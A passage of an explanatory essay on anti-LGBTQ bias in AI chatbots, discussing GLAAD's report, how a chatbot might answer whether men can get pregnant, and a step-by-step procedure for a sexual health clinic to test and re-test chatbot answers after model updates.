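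GLAAD acknowledges that these findings come from "2024-era models", though GPT-2 is much older. It argues that companies disclose so little that outsiders effectively can't determine whether the problems persist. This is only partly right, because outsiders can put the old questions to a new chatbot, even if they may not be able to trace the cause of a bias. Callihoo and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both tested 2026 models from the outside.

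GLAAD may eventually grade chatbots too. According to Axios' *GLAAD warns AI could deepen anti-LGBTQ bias*, GLAAD's first report on social media, in 2021, laid out the issues, and later ones graded the companies. Grades for chatbots would be much more useful if GLAAD published its prompts and repeated the tests on each new model.

GLAAD's privacy recommendation, that companies use information about identity only if the user has actively opted in, conflicts with the way some chatbots work. OpenAI, for example, wants its models to learn from conversations and memories. Someone who mentioned his boyfriend while planning a holiday has not obviously agreed to let that affect a later answer about a headache. But if he later asks about preventing HIV, the same detail could improve the advice. A chatbot could ask before using it, which would respect his privacy but require one extra question.

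### "Can a man get pregnant?"

Suppose someone asks a chatbot on a US government health site whether men can get pregnant. If the chatbot follows the White House's January 2025 definition of sex, under which a man is an adult male, the answer is no. If it follows an inclusive style guide that counts transgender men as men, the answer is yes. The answers conflict because they use different definitions of "man", even though both rest on the same biology.

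A slightly longer reply avoids most of the conflict: "Pregnancy requires a uterus, so males can't get pregnant. Some transgender men have a uterus and can." Both sentences are accurate if "males" refers to sex. A supporter of inclusive wording might dislike "males", and a strict official might regard the second sentence as "transgenderism". But removing that sentence would withhold a medical fact, which is hard to reconcile with the order's demand for truth-seeking. Patients like Sam, the trans man whose hospital didn't recognise that he was in labour, would need that fact.

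A bare "yes" is also a problem, because a pupil or someone reading in a second language may not know the newer meaning of "man" and could be misinformed about reproduction.

Under OpenAI's approach, the right answer also depends partly on who is asking. If the user has said that he is a trans man with a uterus, the answer can be that he may be able to get pregnant. If the user has given no such context, the developer's instructions may determine the wording. OpenAI lets developers direct their own applications within limits it sets. In practice, the agency or clinic running the chatbot therefore has a large influence on the answer and should be the one to check it.

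### A review procedure for clinics

A sexual health clinic could set rules and check a chatbot's answers using methods that researchers have already tried. It would first choose a style guide, record the edition and write down any exceptions. For example, it might follow NIAID's guide but allow "HIV infection" for the biological process. It would also have to decide when to write "women", "people" or both, because otherwise checkers couldn't tell whether an answer broke the rules.

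Next, staff would collect real questions from patients, with their permission and without identifying details. These should include blunt questions, older terms and follow-ups, because polite questions in recommended language are the easiest to answer well. Before anyone sees the chatbot's answers, clinicians would note where sex, anatomy or identity should change the advice.

The clinic could then make three versions of each question: one with no added detail, one with an irrelevant detail such as "I am left-handed", and one with "I am a gay man". The second version is the control. Fifty questions, each asked four times in all three versions, would produce 600 answers. If two raters each read every answer and spent a minute on it, they would need 20 hours in total.

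Four repeats are too few for the most serious risks. If a chatbot wrongly tells transgender men that they don't need cervical screening in one answer out of ten, four repeats have only a 34 percent chance of revealing the error, while thirty have a 96 percent chance. The clinic should repeat a few high-risk questions many times and accept less certainty about minor problems with tone.

Clinicians would check the facts, and paid community raters would judge the wording. The raters should include transgender patients, women who prefer sexed language and people with limited English. The clinic could ask them whether the advice applies to them, as well as whether they like the answer. If a woman doesn't realise that "people with a cervix" includes her, or a transgender man thinks that "women" excludes him, the wording has a practical fault.

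The clinic should keep these scores separate. One false statement about who needs screening is reason enough to delay the launch, while a disputed noun may only need a note explaining the choice. If raters disagree, someone has to decide and record why.

Staff would repeat the test whenever the vendor updates the model, and after any change to the system prompt, style guide or relevant law. Raters would see old and new answers together without knowing which are which. Suppose they compare answers to 100 questions and rate 12 of the new answers worse, 3 better and 85 about the same. If the update had made no difference, a split at least this uneven among the 15 answers rated better or worse would occur about 3.5 percent of the time. That would be a good reason to investigate, even though most answers were about the same.

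A full review after every small update may be too much work for a clinic, which could instead run only the high-risk questions each time and save the full set for major changes. A button for reporting bad answers would help between tests, but it can't replace them, because a patient who gets plausible but wrong advice has no reason to press it.

Someone at the clinic needs the authority to act on the results. If a new version fails on screening, the clinic could return to the previous one. If the vendor has already withdrawn that version, the safest choice is to take the chatbot offline and give patients a phone number until someone fixes the problem.
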